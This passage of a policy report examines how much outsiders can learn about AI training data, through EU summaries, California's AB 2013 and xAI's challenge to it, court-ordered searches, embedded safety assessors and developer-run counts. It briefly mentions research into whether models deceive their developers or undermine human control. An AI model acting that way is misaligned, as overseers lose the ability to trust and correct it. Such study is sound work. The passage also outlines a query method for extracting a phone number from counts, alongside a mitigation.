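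Other summaries have gaps too. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* reports that OpenAI had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. None of the summaries the lab assessed mentioned any data source at issue in current lawsuits over AI training. The lab has since found 80 summaries, and its *GPAI Training Transparency* describes vague and incomplete answers and cites a news report that the AI Office is investigating compliance. Even a strict investigation would not produce counts, because the Commission's notice rules out checks on whether a developer used a specific work.

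### California's law and the challenge to it

California's Assembly Bill 2013, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their datasets, in the words of a federal court quoted in Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). The summary must cover twelve topics, including the sources of the data, when the developer collected it, and whether it contains copyrighted material or personal information, according to Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026). Developers must also give the number of data points but may use general ranges, so this disclosure has the same weakness as the European size bands.

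Elon Musk's company xAI sued California's attorney general in December 2025 over AB 2013, the state's training data law, arguing that its datasets are trade secrets that are "valuable precisely because they are not public" (Bloomberg Law, *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025). In a later motion, xAI added that the law is too vague and takes its property without compensation. On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues, because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win (PPC Land, 2026). xAI has appealed. In its guide to the case, *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, the policy group CAIDP expected a ruling later in 2026 and noted that Anthropic and OpenAI were already working to comply.

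The appeal could also affect stronger disclosure rules. Lawfare explains that laws requiring companies to publish information raise free-speech questions under the First Amendment, and that whether courts uphold them can depend on how strictly they examine them. A law requiring developers to report counts would probably face the same challenge.

### Searches under court order

Copyright plaintiffs can get much closer than the public to counting how often a fact appeared. In September 2024, OpenAI and a group of authors who were suing it agreed on rules for inspecting its training data. The authors' lawyers and experts could examine the data at OpenAI's San Francisco office, on a computer without internet access. They had to sign a confidentiality agreement and leave recording devices outside, and they could take notes but not copy training data into them.

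In the New York Times case, OpenAI gave the newspapers' lawyers and experts two virtual machines for searching its training datasets. In November 2024, the lawyers told the court that they had spent more than 150 hours searching that month when OpenAI engineers erased the programs and search results on one of the machines. OpenAI recovered much of the data, but not the folder structure and file names, which the newspapers needed to show where their articles had been used. The newspapers did not accuse OpenAI of erasing the data on purpose, and OpenAI blamed a configuration change that the newspapers had requested. The newspapers argued that OpenAI was better placed to search its own data.

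A search of training data in a lawsuit can establish how many copies of an article a dataset contains. But other auditors can see the result only if it becomes part of the public court record, and it covers only the works and models in the case. It may also leave out how often the developer used each dataset in training.

### What outside assessors may see

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside safety researchers work in their offices. The published terms do not establish that these researchers can search the pretraining data.

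Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. It also gives training information as an example of commercially sensitive material that the company can't share publicly. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six people from METR have about as much access to internal tools as the company's in-house risk assessors. If those assessors can search the pretraining corpus, METR may be able to as well, but the article does not mention training data.

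Readers outside the company might not learn the result anyway. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, though METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. A single count might be easier to clear for publication than that evidence, but nobody appears to have tried to get one cleared.

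OpenAI announced its arrangements with four organizations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on November 16, 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the company as offering access to "training and evaluation data", among other things, according to what each assessment needs. "Training data" could include the pretraining corpus, but the individual assessments mostly concern later stages:

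- METR will first examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model is rewarded for good attempts at tasks. It can see records of those attempts, versions of the model saved during the run, and monitoring records.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks to review selected tests of the finished models' behaviour. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists models, transcripts and safety documents, but no pretraining data, and states that the access is not comparable to an employee's.
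- Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, will get "relevant training data" for its first stage. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working for four months on whether models try to undermine human control. Pretraining documents might be relevant to that, but the terms do not specify them.
- Goodfire will analyze the models' internal workings and help monitor training runs.

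Some safety researchers think this access is too narrow. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes one who objects that the assessors cannot read internal Slack messages and that few of them seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Under its terms, Transluce can ask OpenAI for more access during the pilot and will publish what it requested and whether OpenAI agreed. An assessor with similar rights could ask OpenAI to count how often a short list of names appears in the pretraining data, and the public would learn of even a refusal.

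### Asking the developer to count

The easiest way to get an exact number is for the developer to run the search and publish only the result. In *Language Model Developers Should Report Train-Test Overlap*, Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2024) proposed that developers either release their training data or report how much of each benchmark it contains. Measuring that overlap requires the same kind of search as counting names or facts. Of the 30 developers they reviewed, four had released their data and five had published overlap statistics.

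Searching the training data takes little computation. At about four bytes per token, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens takes up 60 terabytes. A hundred machines that each read one gigabyte per second could scan it for thousands of strings at once in ten minutes. A developer that expects regular requests could build an index instead.

The developer would need to state exactly what it counted, such as copies in the filtered corpus or exposures during training. If the corpus contains 500 copies of a name, with 100 on pages used seven times in training and 400 on pages used once, the model is exposed to the name 1,100 times. For a fact linking two names, the developer should also report how many passages contain both, and whether the search covered later training stages and synthetic text.

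An auditor who asks a developer how often certain strings appear in its training data can partly check the answer by including test strings in the request. If the model can write out several thousand consecutive words of a novel, a reported count of zero for every sentence in that passage would suggest that the search failed or left out some of the data. An assessor on site at the company could also watch the search run, without taking any text away.

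### Reasons for refusing, and replies

xAI objects to disclosure mainly on trade secrecy grounds. In its motion against the California law, the company stresses how much time and money developers spend finding good data, according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026). But Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* argues that complete summaries would reveal no real secrets, because the major developers all train on roughly the same public data and their lists of domains would be nearly identical.

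That reply is more convincing for lists of domains than for how developers filter and weight their data. FineWeb-Edu and C4 both come from Common Crawl, but Kim and colleagues found that their word frequencies differ. A competitor who could request unlimited counts of ordinary words could probably work out much of a developer's data mix, as Hayase and colleagues did from the order of a tokenizer's merges. A few dozen counts of names would reveal far less, so limiting the number of requests would solve most of this problem.

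Unrestricted access to counts could also expose private details. Suppose the training data contains a person's name followed by their ten-digit phone number. Someone could request the count for the name followed by each possible first digit, keep the digit with a count above zero, and repeat this for each remaining digit, which would reveal the number in at most 100 queries. The developer could prevent this by reporting every count below ten as "fewer than ten". An auditor could then no longer distinguish between counts from zero to nine, but that range is still much narrower than the 3 to 2,900 copies estimated from open corpora for the Sherlock Holmes sentence.

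Legal risk is harder to remove, because a newspaper could use a count of its articles in the training data as evidence in a lawsuit. For the European Commission, this is a reason for disclosure, since one stated purpose of the European summaries is to help rightsholders enforce their rights. But a developer that expects to be sued is unlikely to disclose the count unless a court or a new law requires it.
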